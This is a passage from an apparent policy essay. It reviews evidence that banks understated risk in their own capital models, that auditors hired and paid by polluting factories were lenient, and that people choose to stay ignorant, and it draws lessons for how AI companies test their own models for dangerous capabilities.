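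This finding is the most useful one for AI. When an AI company tests a new model, it often chooses new tests and prompts, its staff interpret the results, and the model has no earlier score. The company could leave all its old results unchanged and still find fewer threshold crossings than a neutral tester would. An outsider who checked only whether the company had lowered old scores would miss this bias. To detect it, someone would have to test the new model independently and compare the results.

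### Other explanations for the German results

Behn and colleagues think the banks "optimised" their capital requirements within the discretion the rules allowed. They do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they consider several other explanations.

Banks may have chosen which portfolios to move to IRB first. Starting with the safest ones would have given IRB loans lower PDs for a good reason, but it cannot explain why PDs differed for the same firm or why IRB loans defaulted more often. Banks could also have started with the portfolios whose risk models were too optimistic. Supervisors examined every model before approving it, which would have made this difficult, and the bias was concentrated in loans made after the reform. Banks may also have favoured models whose PDs were too low for safe borrowers and too high for risky ones, because such a model could pass a check on its average and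 still save capital. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but the PDs on IRB loans were also too low on average. Choosing a model to save capital in this way would itself be strategic misreporting.

A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. Suppose a borrower's true PD is 1% and three banks honestly estimate it at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. Under IRB, the bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and is likely to win the business. The central bank then records a PD of 0.5%, although the three estimates were right on average and nobody chose a figure to save capital. This would also explain why the bias appeared in new loans. Behn and colleagues reply that the higher interest rates suggest the banks knew these borrowers were risky, because a bank that won a loan by underestimating the risk should have charged less. This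 is reasonable, but it depends on the small set of interest rates, and they say they cannot rule out that some of the bias came from the winner's curse.

The rules may also have been too rigid. A loan officer could override a PD that looked wrong, but a bank that did this often would draw the supervisor's attention. The bank might therefore have kept using an outdated model for its PDs while setting interest rates with newer information. This would explain the higher interest rates without any intent to mislead. Behn and colleagues answer that the gap between risk weights and losses was wider under advanced IRB, where banks had more freedom. That comparison is weak. The results on bank capital are a better answer, because rigid rules do not explain why a bank with less capital would report a lower PD for the same firm.

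Finally, supervisors may have noticed the low PDs and tolerated them, to help banks adopt IRB and to encourage lending. IRB banks did increase their lending by about 9% compared with other banks after the reform. Behn and colleagues quote speeches by central bankers who seemed to regard the problem as unwelcome, including Janet Yellen in 2013 and Jens Weidmann in 2014. But these speeches came after the period studied, so they are weak evidence of what supervisors knew at the time. It is still unclear whether supervisors missed the problem, tolerated it or gave in to pressure from the banks. The answer matters for judging the supervisors, but in each case the banks reported PDs that were too low.

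### Banks that rate the same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default (PD). Plosser and Santos (2018) compared these estimates in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, using data on 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan in each quarter, they measured how far each bank's PD was from the median PD its lenders reported.

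The banks differed consistently, with one reporting PDs 25% below the median on average and another reporting PDs 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point less of Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind. The 2014 draft of the study estimated that the gap between banks with low and high capital could change a loan portfolio's risk-weighted assets (RWA) by as much as 33%, while Plosser and Santos gave a figure of up to 20% in slides on the same work.

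These banks all lent to the same borrower through the same loan, so differences between their portfolios cannot explain the result. Reverse causation is also unlikely, because a low estimated probability of default reduces a bank's risk-weighted assets and raises its reported capital ratio, which would tend to hide the pattern.

Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time to test whether banks with little capital are just more relaxed about risk and honestly believe that their borrowers are safe. A bank's PDs were still lower when its capital was lower. They also tested whether banks were joining only the loans they considered unusually safe, a version of the winner's curse. Choosier banks did report lower PDs, but this did not account for the link with capital. The link was even stronger among the banks that had arranged the loans, in the first quarter after each loan was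 made. Those banks had less freedom to choose their loans because they usually had to keep a share.

Interest rates again suggest that the banks left information out of their PDs. At banks with little capital, the bank's own PDs explained less of the interest rates it charged than at banks with more capital. These rates come from a commercial database of loan terms, so the test avoids the main weakness of the German evidence. Plosser and Santos did not compare PDs with later defaults, so their results show that banks with little capital were more optimistic than other lenders, but not how far any bank's PDs were from the true risk.

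The American and German results seem to disagree on which borrowers had the most biased PDs. In the American data, the link with capital was stronger for riskier borrowers. Plosser and Santos explain this with the same Basel formula that Behn and colleagues used to predict more bias for safe borrowers. They argue that when a PD is high, a bank has to cut it further to save the same amount of capital. Part of the disagreement arises because Behn and colleagues measured bias in proportional terms, while Plosser and Santos measured it in percentage points. Cutting a PD of 0.5% by 30% lowers it by 0.15 points, while cutting a PD of 3% by 12% lowers it by 0.36 points. Both results can therefore be true, but because the formula can support either prediction, it is weaker evidence of motive than the results on capital.

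In both studies, bias was smaller when outsiders had more information. In the American data, the link with capital was weaker for companies with publicly traded shares. In the German data, the gap in PDs was smaller for the few firms with a rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were more careful with these firms because supervisors could compare the two ratings.

### Banks that forecast their trading losses

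The Basel rules require banks to forecast the loss they should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank that trades aggressively should report a larger figure than a cautious bank, but if both are honest, they should exceed their forecasts equally often. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) therefore uses how often banks exceeded their forecasts to distinguish under-reporting risk from taking it. The paper draws on quarterly figures from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013.

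If a bank is honest and has a good risk model, its trading losses should exceed its forecast about 0.63 times a quarter. The average was close to this, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 during the crisis of 2007–2009. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its forecast 1.17 more times in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that such a bank was under-reporting its trading risk by about 20%. The effect of low equity was much stronger in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when raising new capital was especially difficult.

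There may also be an innocent explanation, since a bank that was badly prepared for the crisis could have lost capital and had a failing risk model at the same time. To address this, Begley and colleagues used a Basel rule that brings a penalty and closer scrutiny once a bank's losses exceed its forecasts on five days in a year. A bank with no more than three such days in the past nine months can expect to stay below that limit, so it has a good reason to be careful. A bank with four or more can expect to reach the limit anyway, so it has less to lose from another low forecast.

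Banks that expected to stay below the limit exceeded their forecasts an average of 0.28 times in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 times for banks that expected to reach it. Some of this difference must be due to worse risk models, since the banks that expected to reach the limit had already exceeded their forecasts more often. But the difference was almost as large among banks just below and just above the limit, whose models should have been of similar quality. Low equity also had a stronger effect on the banks that expected to reach the limit. The main weakness of this evidence is that only 24 of the 445 observations fall just above the limit.

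Banks can lower a risk forecast in many ways, such as by choosing the simulation method and how many years of past prices to use. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that these choices systematically affected the risk that banks reported, and that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. An AI company makes similar choices when it decides which tests to run and how many attempts to allow.

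### Evidence from 21 countries and some qualifications

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) examined 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a supervisor approved a bank for the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the ratio of its risk-weighted assets to its total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points. For an average bank, this raised the capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% with no new capital. The fall alone does not show bias, because regulators had meant IRB to reduce capital requirements slightly, and better measurement or a shift to safer loans could have the same effect.

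Reported risk fell more at banks with little capital, in countries with weaker rules for outside auditors, and where one supervisor had many IRB banks to watch. Before banks failed, reported risk rose at those that had not adopted IRB, as it should have, but fell at those that had adopted IRB and had little capital. These patterns are evidence of bias. Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that honest modelling mistakes would not depend on how strict supervision was, but that is probably too strong, since a good auditor can catch honest mistakes too.

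Their study uses figures for whole banks, so it cannot compare two ratings of the same borrower. Controlling for types of loan left only 148 observations, and the average fall in reported risk was no longer statistically significant, although the fall at banks with little capital still was. They also found no difference between the foundation and advanced versions of IRB, which is another reason to doubt the German result on discretion.

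However, Barakova and Palvia (2014) found that American banks' risk weights under advanced IRB closely matched how their loans performed. The estimates could still have been biased, because a bank can rank its loans correctly by risk and still underestimate the risk of them all, as the German banks did.

*An analysis of the consistency of banks’ internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017), which uses German loan records from the same years as Behn and colleagues, reports that banks' PDs for the same borrower varied widely, but that consistent differences in how optimistic banks were explained only 5% of the variation in PDs. An average bias of 22 to 29% can exist within this much variation, but nobody could recognise it from a single loan. Behn and colleagues needed tens of thousands of ratings to find it. An AI company tests only a few new models a year, so a similar bias in its results would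 be much harder to distinguish from chance.

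## What bank supervisors found, and the floor they set under banks' own estimates

Researchers who study bank loans have to work with whatever ratings the banks produced. Supervisors, by contrast, have asked many banks to rate the same list of borrowers and have sent inspectors to examine the banks' risk models. They have also limited how much a bank can gain from a low estimate.

### Thirty-two banks and one list of borrowers

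In June 2012, the average risk weight on credit ranged from 11% to 62% across 67 large banks. Much of this variation was legitimate, because some banks hold safer assets than others. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the Basel rules, estimated that differences in the banks' assets explained up to three quarters of it. To study the rest, the Committee gave 32 large banks a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies.

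Each bank reported its PD for the listed borrowers it was actually exposed to, and banks on advanced IRB also reported how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted. The loans were hypothetical. The Committee set no loan size and mostly told banks to assume an ordinary unsecured loan.

According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. They disagreed most about losses. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates was 25 to 35 percentage points wide.

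The Committee then estimated how much these differences could change a bank's capital ratio. It compared each bank's risk weights with the median for the same borrowers, assumed that every bank had a capital ratio of 10%, and recalculated the ratio using the median weights. For example, a bank might have €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets (RWA), of which €40 billion comes from loans like those on the list. If its weights on those loans are a third below the median, using the median would raise the €40 billion to €60 billion. Total RWA would then be €120 billion, and the capital ratio would fall from 10% to 8.3%.

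In the real exercise, the ratios of 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of 10%, while the most extreme moved by about two points, a fifth of the ratio. These figures are rough because they assume that a bank's other loans to governments, banks and companies differed from the median by as much as those on the list, and the list covered less than 10% of the average bank's corporate lending.

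A spread like this can arise without any bank manipulating its figures. Governments, banks and large companies default so rarely that two honest analysts who had watched 100 of them for ten years without a default could easily choose PDs that differed by a factor of three.

The Committee's staff visited 12 of the banks and heard other innocent explanations. Several outliers had applied data on mid-sized companies to very large, safe ones. Others had used judgement to adjust their estimates because they had so few defaults to learn from. National supervisors also differed in how they read the rules.

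Close agreement would not have proved the banks right either. If all 32 had cut their estimated default probabilities by 30%, the median would have fallen too, and the comparison would have shown nothing unusual. The Committee acknowledged that nobody knew the true risk and that two banks with identical figures could both be wrong. Differences between banks' estimates become evidence of strategic misreporting when the low estimates come from the banks with the most to gain, as Plosser and Santos found for American banks that were short of capital.

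### What inspectors found in approved risk models

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2016 and 2021. It examined risk models that supervisors had already approved. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) lists more than 5,800 problems, about 30% of them severe.

For loans to households and small firms, inspectors found at least one severe problem with the estimated probability of default in 67% of the investigations. Where they reviewed the estimate of losses after a default, they found a severe problem 95% of the time. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using their own models, with corrections. In 74% of its 253 formal decisions, it restricted a model, for example by requiring a higher estimate until the bank had fixed the problem.

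The ECB expected the restrictions and the model changes it approved to raise RWA by about €275 billion, or 12% of the RWA that the examined models covered. At the basic 8% requirement, that is €22 billion of capital. The median bank's ratio of top-quality capital to RWA fell by about half a percentage point.

The 12% does not measure the size of the banks' bias. The ECB concentrated on the most important credit risk models and on the topics most likely to cause unjustified differences, so its findings may not be typical. Some problems arose because the rules had been unclear or national supervisors had interpreted them differently.

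The corrections also mainly raised banks' capital requirements. The ECB acted immediately when a problem had made a bank's requirement too low. Suppose two banks should each report RWA of 100, but honest errors lead one to report 90 and the other 110, so their total is still correct. If a supervisor raises the 90 to 100 and leaves the 110 alone, the total rises by 5%, even though the banks were not biased on average.

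However, inspectors could correct only what they could show to be wrong. The ECB was more likely to order changes when the rules prescribed a calculation, whereas it often asked banks to document and justify methods they were free to design themselves. The corrections may therefore have been weakest where banks had the most discretion, which is where theory predicts the most bias.

The review is better evidence about how reliable supervisors' approval was than about banks' motives. Supervisors had accepted all of these models, yet the review found serious problems in most of them. Fixing the problems was also slow. The ECB gave banks 12 to 18 months to comply with more than 40% of its orders, and longer for about a third.

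### More recent comparisons

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed banking rules for the EU, compares banks' estimates every year. Its latest report (EBA, June 2026) used data from 99 banks for the end of 2024. The EBA also asked national supervisors and the ECB whether the differences between banks were justified. For several types of loan, the supervisors judged about 10 to 13% of the estimates to be too low without good reason. They rarely judged more than 5% to be too high.

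These figures are more informative than the ECB's €275 billion because they count errors in both directions. But EU law requires supervisors to act only when a bank's unexplained difference lowers its capital requirement, so they may look harder for low estimates than for high ones.

Other results in the report are more favourable to the banks. For loans to companies, the range that contained nearly all banks' average PDs narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. For every type of loan, the average PD was higher than the ten-year average default rate. Behn and colleagues had found the opposite for German IRB loans between 2008 and 2012.

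Part of that contrast comes from the periods covered, because the decade to 2024 included a pandemic but no banking crisis like that of 2008, and a PD is supposed to allow for bad years and add a margin for error. The EBA also warns that defaults on most types of household loan have risen since 2022, in some cases faster than the PDs have.

Banks make a separate estimate of PD for their financial accounts, and in most cases it was lower than the one they gave supervisors. It might have been higher if banks privately thought their loans were riskier than they told supervisors. At the median bank, the accounting PD was 81% of the regulatory PD for loans to larger companies under advanced IRB, and 63% for home mortgages.

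This is only modest evidence against the idea that most banks now understate their regulatory PDs, because regulatory PDs include minimum values and safety margins that accounting PDs do not. Banks also have a reason to keep their accounting PDs low, since a lower PD lets them set aside less for future losses and report higher profits.

The bias in Europe may well be smaller than it was in the years after 2007. If so, supervisors probably deserve some of the credit, because they have spent a decade tightening the rules and repairing models. Banks were supposed to finish most of the repairs by January 2022, and the EBA expected some to continue into 2026. This supervision takes a lot of time and expertise, and it still depends on someone noticing that an estimate is wrong.

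### A floor under the total

The output floor limits the damage from a low estimate without anyone having to show that the estimate is wrong. The Basel Committee agreed on it in 2017 as part of the last round of the Basel III reforms, which also banned internal models for some risks and set minimum values for probabilities of default and other inputs. The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise their risk weights when their own models set their capital requirements.

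Under the floor, a bank calculates its RWA twice, once with its own approved models and once with the standardised approach. It then uses

RWA = max(own figure, 72.5% of the standardised figure)

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* gives an example of a bank whose own figure is 76 and whose standardised figure is 140. The floor is 72.5% of the standardised figure, or 101.5, so the bank must use 101.5 instead of 76. This raises its basic capital requirement from 6.1 to 8.1.

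The most a bank can gain from using its own models is therefore a 27.5% reduction from the standardised figure. How much the floor discourages a low estimate depends on where the bank starts. Take three banks with a standardised figure of 140, each of which reports an own figure 20 below its honest one:

| Honest own figure | Reported own figure | RWA saved without a floor | RWA saved with the floor |
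|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 110 | 20 | 20 |
| 115 | 95 | 20 | 13.5 |
| 95 | 75 | 20 | 0 |

The floor doesn't affect the bank in the top row, which saves as much by misreporting as it did before. The bank in the bottom row gains nothing from a low estimate, but it must hold capital against RWA of 101.5 even though its honest estimate is 95. Because its own estimate no longer affects its capital requirement, it has less reason to spend money on making that estimate accurate.

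The floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank can still use a very low figure for one kind of loan. In the Basel example, the bank's own figure for one group of assets is 5 and the standardised figure is 32. If the bank's other figures all matched the standardised ones, its total would be 113, which is above the floor of 101.5, and it could keep the 5.

Behn and colleagues' German figures allow a rough test of how much bias the floor would catch. If we treat all the IRB loans in their calculation as one bank's portfolio and assume that the borrowers had no credit ratings, the standardised weight is 100%. The capital requirement based on the reported PDs was about €46 billion, and actual default rates would have raised it to about €80 billion. A 72.5% floor would have raised it to about €58 billion, closing a little more than a third of the gap.

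This is a substantial correction for a rule that needs only arithmetic, but most of the bias would have remained. The result also depends on treating the banks as a single group, because the floor would have constrained some of them heavily and others not at all.

The floor is possible only because banking has a second figure that does not come from the bank's own models, and AI companies have no agreed equivalent for dangerous abilities. The second figure also has to be reasonably good. Standardised weights are crude, and a floor based on them can require a careful bank to hold too much capital against safe loans.

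### Whether a floor makes other banks more optimistic

Colliard's objection to floors concerns the banks that the floors do not bind. His theory mainly covers a leverage ratio, which requires a minimum amount of capital for a bank's total lending regardless of risk, but he extends the argument to floors based on the standardised approach. *Rational blinders*, an earlier version of the work, applies it directly to floors on risk weights.

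Colliard finds that, with only one bank in the market, such a limit always reduces misreporting, because the bank has no reason to report risk below it. But a bank with very safe loans must then hold more capital than it needs, so it lends less.

When there are many banks, this fall in lending by the safest ones makes loans scarcer and raises interest rates. Riskier banks that the limit does not bind then earn more on each additional loan, so they report more optimistic risk models to lend more. The safe banks end up with less debt relative to their capital and the risky banks with more, which may be the reverse of what the regulator wanted.

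The logic is sound, but it depends on a chain of effects that may be weak in practice. In Colliard's theory, banks cannot raise new capital and borrowers cannot get loans elsewhere, though real borrowers often can. Banks now use IRB for less than half of the lending in the EBA's EU data. Lenders on the standardised approach could take over some of the lending that the floor discourages, which would hold interest rates down. These lenders cannot lower their capital requirements by reporting a lower PD.

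The output floor also limits the response that Colliard describes. A bank that becomes more optimistic can lower its RWA only to 72.5% of its standardised figure. Because standardised weights vary with the type of loan, the output floor takes some account of risk, unlike a leverage ratio.

Colliard's theory gives the direction of the effect but not its size for real banks. In his 2015 abstract, Colliard called limits unrelated to risk "counter-productive". He dropped that description from the abstract of the version published in 2019, where he gave more attention to supervisors who audit risk models. The EBA's latest data are from the end of 2024, the day before the EU's floor took effect, so they cannot show the floor's effects.

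Colliard's more convincing criticism is that a floor leaves the incentive unchanged for any bank well above it. He would prefer a capital requirement that responds less to the bank's estimate at every level. If the rules used the average of a bank's own figure and its standardised figure, each of the three banks in the table would save 10 by reporting 20 too little, including the one that the floor does not affect. The drawback is that an honest bank with safe loans would get only half the reduction in its requirement that those loans justify. Where supervisors can penalise banks for surprising losses, Colliard ranks such penalties above both methods.

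The case for the floor is stronger than the case against it, provided that supervisors treat it as a limit on the damage and keep checking the estimates above it. This is because the floor certainly limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, while the effect Colliard warns about is possible but hasn't been measured.

### What governments did with the floor

The Basel Committee originally wanted the floor to start at 50% in 2022 and reach 72.5% in 2027. In March 2020 it delayed the start by a year. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all missed the new date, and they have since taken different approaches.

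The EU introduced the floor at 50% in January 2025 and is raising it in steps. It stands at 55% in December 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. But the EU also made the floor less binding by temporarily letting banks use lower standardised weights for some property loans and for companies without a credit rating, as the ECB (2023) explained when the law was still a proposal.

The exception for unrated companies makes the floor depend partly on the bank's own estimate. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank may use a weight of 65% instead of 100% until the end of 2032 if it estimates the company's PD at 0.5% or less. This reduces the effective floor for such a loan from 72.5% to about 47%. A bank that reports a PD of 0.4% when the true figure is 0.6% therefore lowers both the risk weight it calculates and the floor meant to constrain it.

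The exception would have made a large difference for the German loans. Most of the lending went to companies with reported PDs below 0.5%. With the lower weight, the floor for the combined portfolio would have been about €43 billion, less than the €46 billion that the banks' own estimates already required, so it would have closed none of the gap.

Even so, the full floor would be expensive for some banks. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reported that the floor would add about €500 billion to EU banks' RWA by 2033, after the temporary exceptions have ended. That is nearly twice the increase from the ECB's five-year review.

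Banks pressed for a softer floor when the European Commission consulted on the sector's competitiveness in 2026. Wilkes reports in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (2026) that France's banking supervisor wants permanent changes to the floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting. Walker found in *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) that, of the options for reform, making the temporary exceptions permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033. The floor could then stay at 72.5% of the standardised figure while that figure became smaller.

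The EU has not yet decided. The EBA was aiming to give its advice on changes to the capital rules before the end of 2026 (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*). The Commission planned its banking reform for early 2027 (Euronews, 2026, *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment*). Any change may take much longer to become law, because the package is large and controversial (Wilkes, 2026, *EU’s plan to get competitive faces big legislative hurdles*).

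The United Kingdom's floor is due to start in January 2027. In March 2026, American regulators proposed dropping most internal models instead of putting a floor under them. In *Europe's next chore*, Wilkes (2026) described this as a rejection of the floor that left the EU with difficult decisions. The American proposal is still compatible with the international rules, since the Basel Committee counts a country as compliant if it allows only the standardised approach.

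The American approach would remove the incentive to underestimate risk, which a floor only limits, because a bank's own PD estimates would no longer affect its capital requirement. But it would also ignore what the bank knows about its borrowers. Loans to two companies in the same standardised category would require the same capital even if the bank knew that one company was three times as likely to default as the other. The bank might then prefer to lend to the riskier company because it would pay more interest.

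## What experiments show about who picks and pays the tester

The bank studies compare firms whose incentives already differed, so other differences between them could explain part of the results. An experiment avoids this problem by changing the incentive for a randomly chosen group. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year trial of this kind with factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

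### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Before the experiment, each factory in this part of the scheme chose and paid a certified private auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and send the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

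The rules included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. The regulator also used its powers, cutting off the utilities of about 10% of the factories at least once in the year before the trial.

Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but visiting a typical textile plant and analysing the samples cost about $800, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

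The trial covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a common fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

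The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of those auditors' readings without warning them.

### Why readings just below a limit are suspicious

The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At factories that hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it.

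Pollution varies with the fuel, the equipment and the day's production, and nothing physical happens to smoke at the limit of 150 milligrams. Readings should therefore spread smoothly across the limit, with about as many just above it as just below. If many are just below and very few just above, someone has probably taken the limit into account.

The colleges found only 19% of readings in the range just under the limit, where the testers' readings had piled up, and 59% above the limit. If the testers' readings had been true, the colleges would have found the same pile-up. True readings could have piled up there if factories wanted to spend as little as possible on cleaning their smoke and so aimed to finish slightly under the limit, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most factories could only just meet.

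The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to protect a client has no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. So the auditors were probably inventing readings as well as being lenient with dirty factories.

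Another innocent explanation, that factories ran their filters harder on audit days, cannot account for most of the gap. Factories could do this because auditors arranged their visits in advance, while the colleges arrived unannounced. But auditors in the new system also arranged their visits in advance, and their readings were much closer to the colleges'.

A pile-up is visible only in a large set of readings, so a single AI model's score just under a limit is much weaker evidence. The absence of a pile-up does not prove honesty either, because an auditor could invent readings spread well below the limit.

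### What happened when the incentives changed

The new system removed most of the false reporting:

| | Factory hired the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

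At factories that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while the colleges found about 56% (last row).

Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the factory than when the factory had hired it. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain this difference. When Duflo and colleagues also took the colleges' readings into account, the difference for these firms was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

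About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

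Almost all of the drop in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. More accurate reports reduced pollution mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

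### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each measure depended on the others. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

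The accuracy bonus started a year later, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. Auditors in the new system had been reporting less pollution over time, but their reported readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the main results because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. At about the same time, auditors also learned how the researchers scored their accuracy, which may have made them more careful.

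A reform in Italy gives a better idea of the effect of changing only how auditors are chosen. In 2011, the government stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' budgets and began assigning them at random. The change was part of an austerity package, and the rest of the package took effect immediately. But each town switched to random assignment only when its current auditor's term ended, as Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains, so researchers could compare towns that had switched with those that had not.

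Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The effect was largest where the old auditor was most likely to have been too close to the mayor, as expected if there had been a conflict of interest. It was also larger when the new auditor had more expertise, so random assignment could do harm if it replaced a biased expert with an independent auditor who understood less. The study measured towns' finances, not audit accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about under-detection.

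### How far the Gujarat results apply elsewhere

The same firms in Gujarat reported differently depending on who had hired them, which is evidence that the hiring arrangement affected their reports. The old system there may have been so bad that almost any reform would have improved it. That is a good reason not to expect an 80% fall in false reports elsewhere, but a weaker reason to doubt that false reports would fall.

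The improvement may also fade. Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff who re-measure pollution could start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat extended random assignment across the state in 2015, and 3ie, a funder of the trial, says the new scheme also includes fixed fees and re-measurement by academic experts. But neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives new figures for the auditors' accuracy, so it is unclear whether the gains have lasted.

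For AI, the biggest difference is how easily someone can check the tester. A college could repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment about ten days later, and the result did not depend much on the college's skill or imagination. The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, the tester's skill at drawing out what the model can do. If a second team gets a higher score, the first team may have been lenient, or the second may have found a better prompt. A bonus for matching the second team's result would work only if that team was a reliable standard.

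The Gujarat auditors were outsiders, so the trial applies most directly to third-party evaluators that an AI company chooses and pays. It shows that an outside auditor still has a conflict of interest if their next contract depends on pleasing the client.

### People who choose not to look

An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. Laboratory experiments show that people can also avoid inconvenient facts without deceiving anyone else.

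In an experiment reported in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Their choice also decided whether another person received $1 or $5. Taking the $6 might cost the other person $4, or it might be better for both. Participants could click a button to find out which, at no cost.

In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), when participants could avoid learning whether taking an extra dollar would hurt someone, 44% did. Participants given this option were also less generous than those who knew about the harm from the start. The usual explanation is that people who do not look can take the $6 and still believe they would have been generous if they had known.

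Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result in a double-blind version of the experiment, which makes it less likely that participants were only trying to impress the experimenter. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. When participants could avoid the information, the share of generous choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it.

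An AI company's staff could skip a test in the same way while sincerely believing they would act on a dangerous finding.

Selfishness may not be the main cause of willful ignorance. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, gave 878 people a series of similar choices. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 23% left the charity's payment hidden. When they divided it between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20% still left one payment hidden.

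Of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only about 21% behaved as if they were looking for an excuse. A third ignored the information in every situation, which suggests they were not paying attention. Another 19% seemed to be avoiding difficult trade-offs. These shares are approximate because tho Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from choices.

The charity fared about the same whatever participants' reason for not looking, because those who did not know that a choice would hurt it had no reason to give up money. Similarly, an AI company that has not found that its model has crossed a danger threshold has less reason to add costly safeguards, whether its staff avoided the test on purpose or never thought to run it.

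The motive matters for choosing a remedy. A penalty for deliberately avoiding information would not change the behavior of people who were only inattentive, but changing the default might work on both groups. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when the information appeared by default and they had to choose to hide it. For AI companies, this suggests running important tests automatically and requiring staff to give a reason for skipping one.

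Sharing a decision can also make people more selfish. In another experiment by Dana and colleagues, two people each made a choice, and a third person lost money only if both chose selfishly. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) reports that each was then much more likely to choose selfishly than when either could cause the loss alone. Several people usually help decide whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, so each may feel less responsible for a missed danger.

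These effects vary widely. Across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua reviewed, the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, and small changes in wording could make a large difference. Some experiments found no effect. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* found none for bribery, possibly because people who do not think taking a bribe is seriously wrong do not need an excuse for it.

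Most participants in this research were students or online workers making decisions about small sums. Avoidance could be more or less common in an AI safety team. Its members are paid to look for danger, and their colleagues may notice if they skip a test. But they may also be under pressure to release a model on time, and a serious test can take weeks, so a team that skips one can reasonably say that it ran out of time. Participants in the experiments did not have that excuse, because they could find out by pressing a free button.

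## What AI companies say about the pressure, and how they changed their rules

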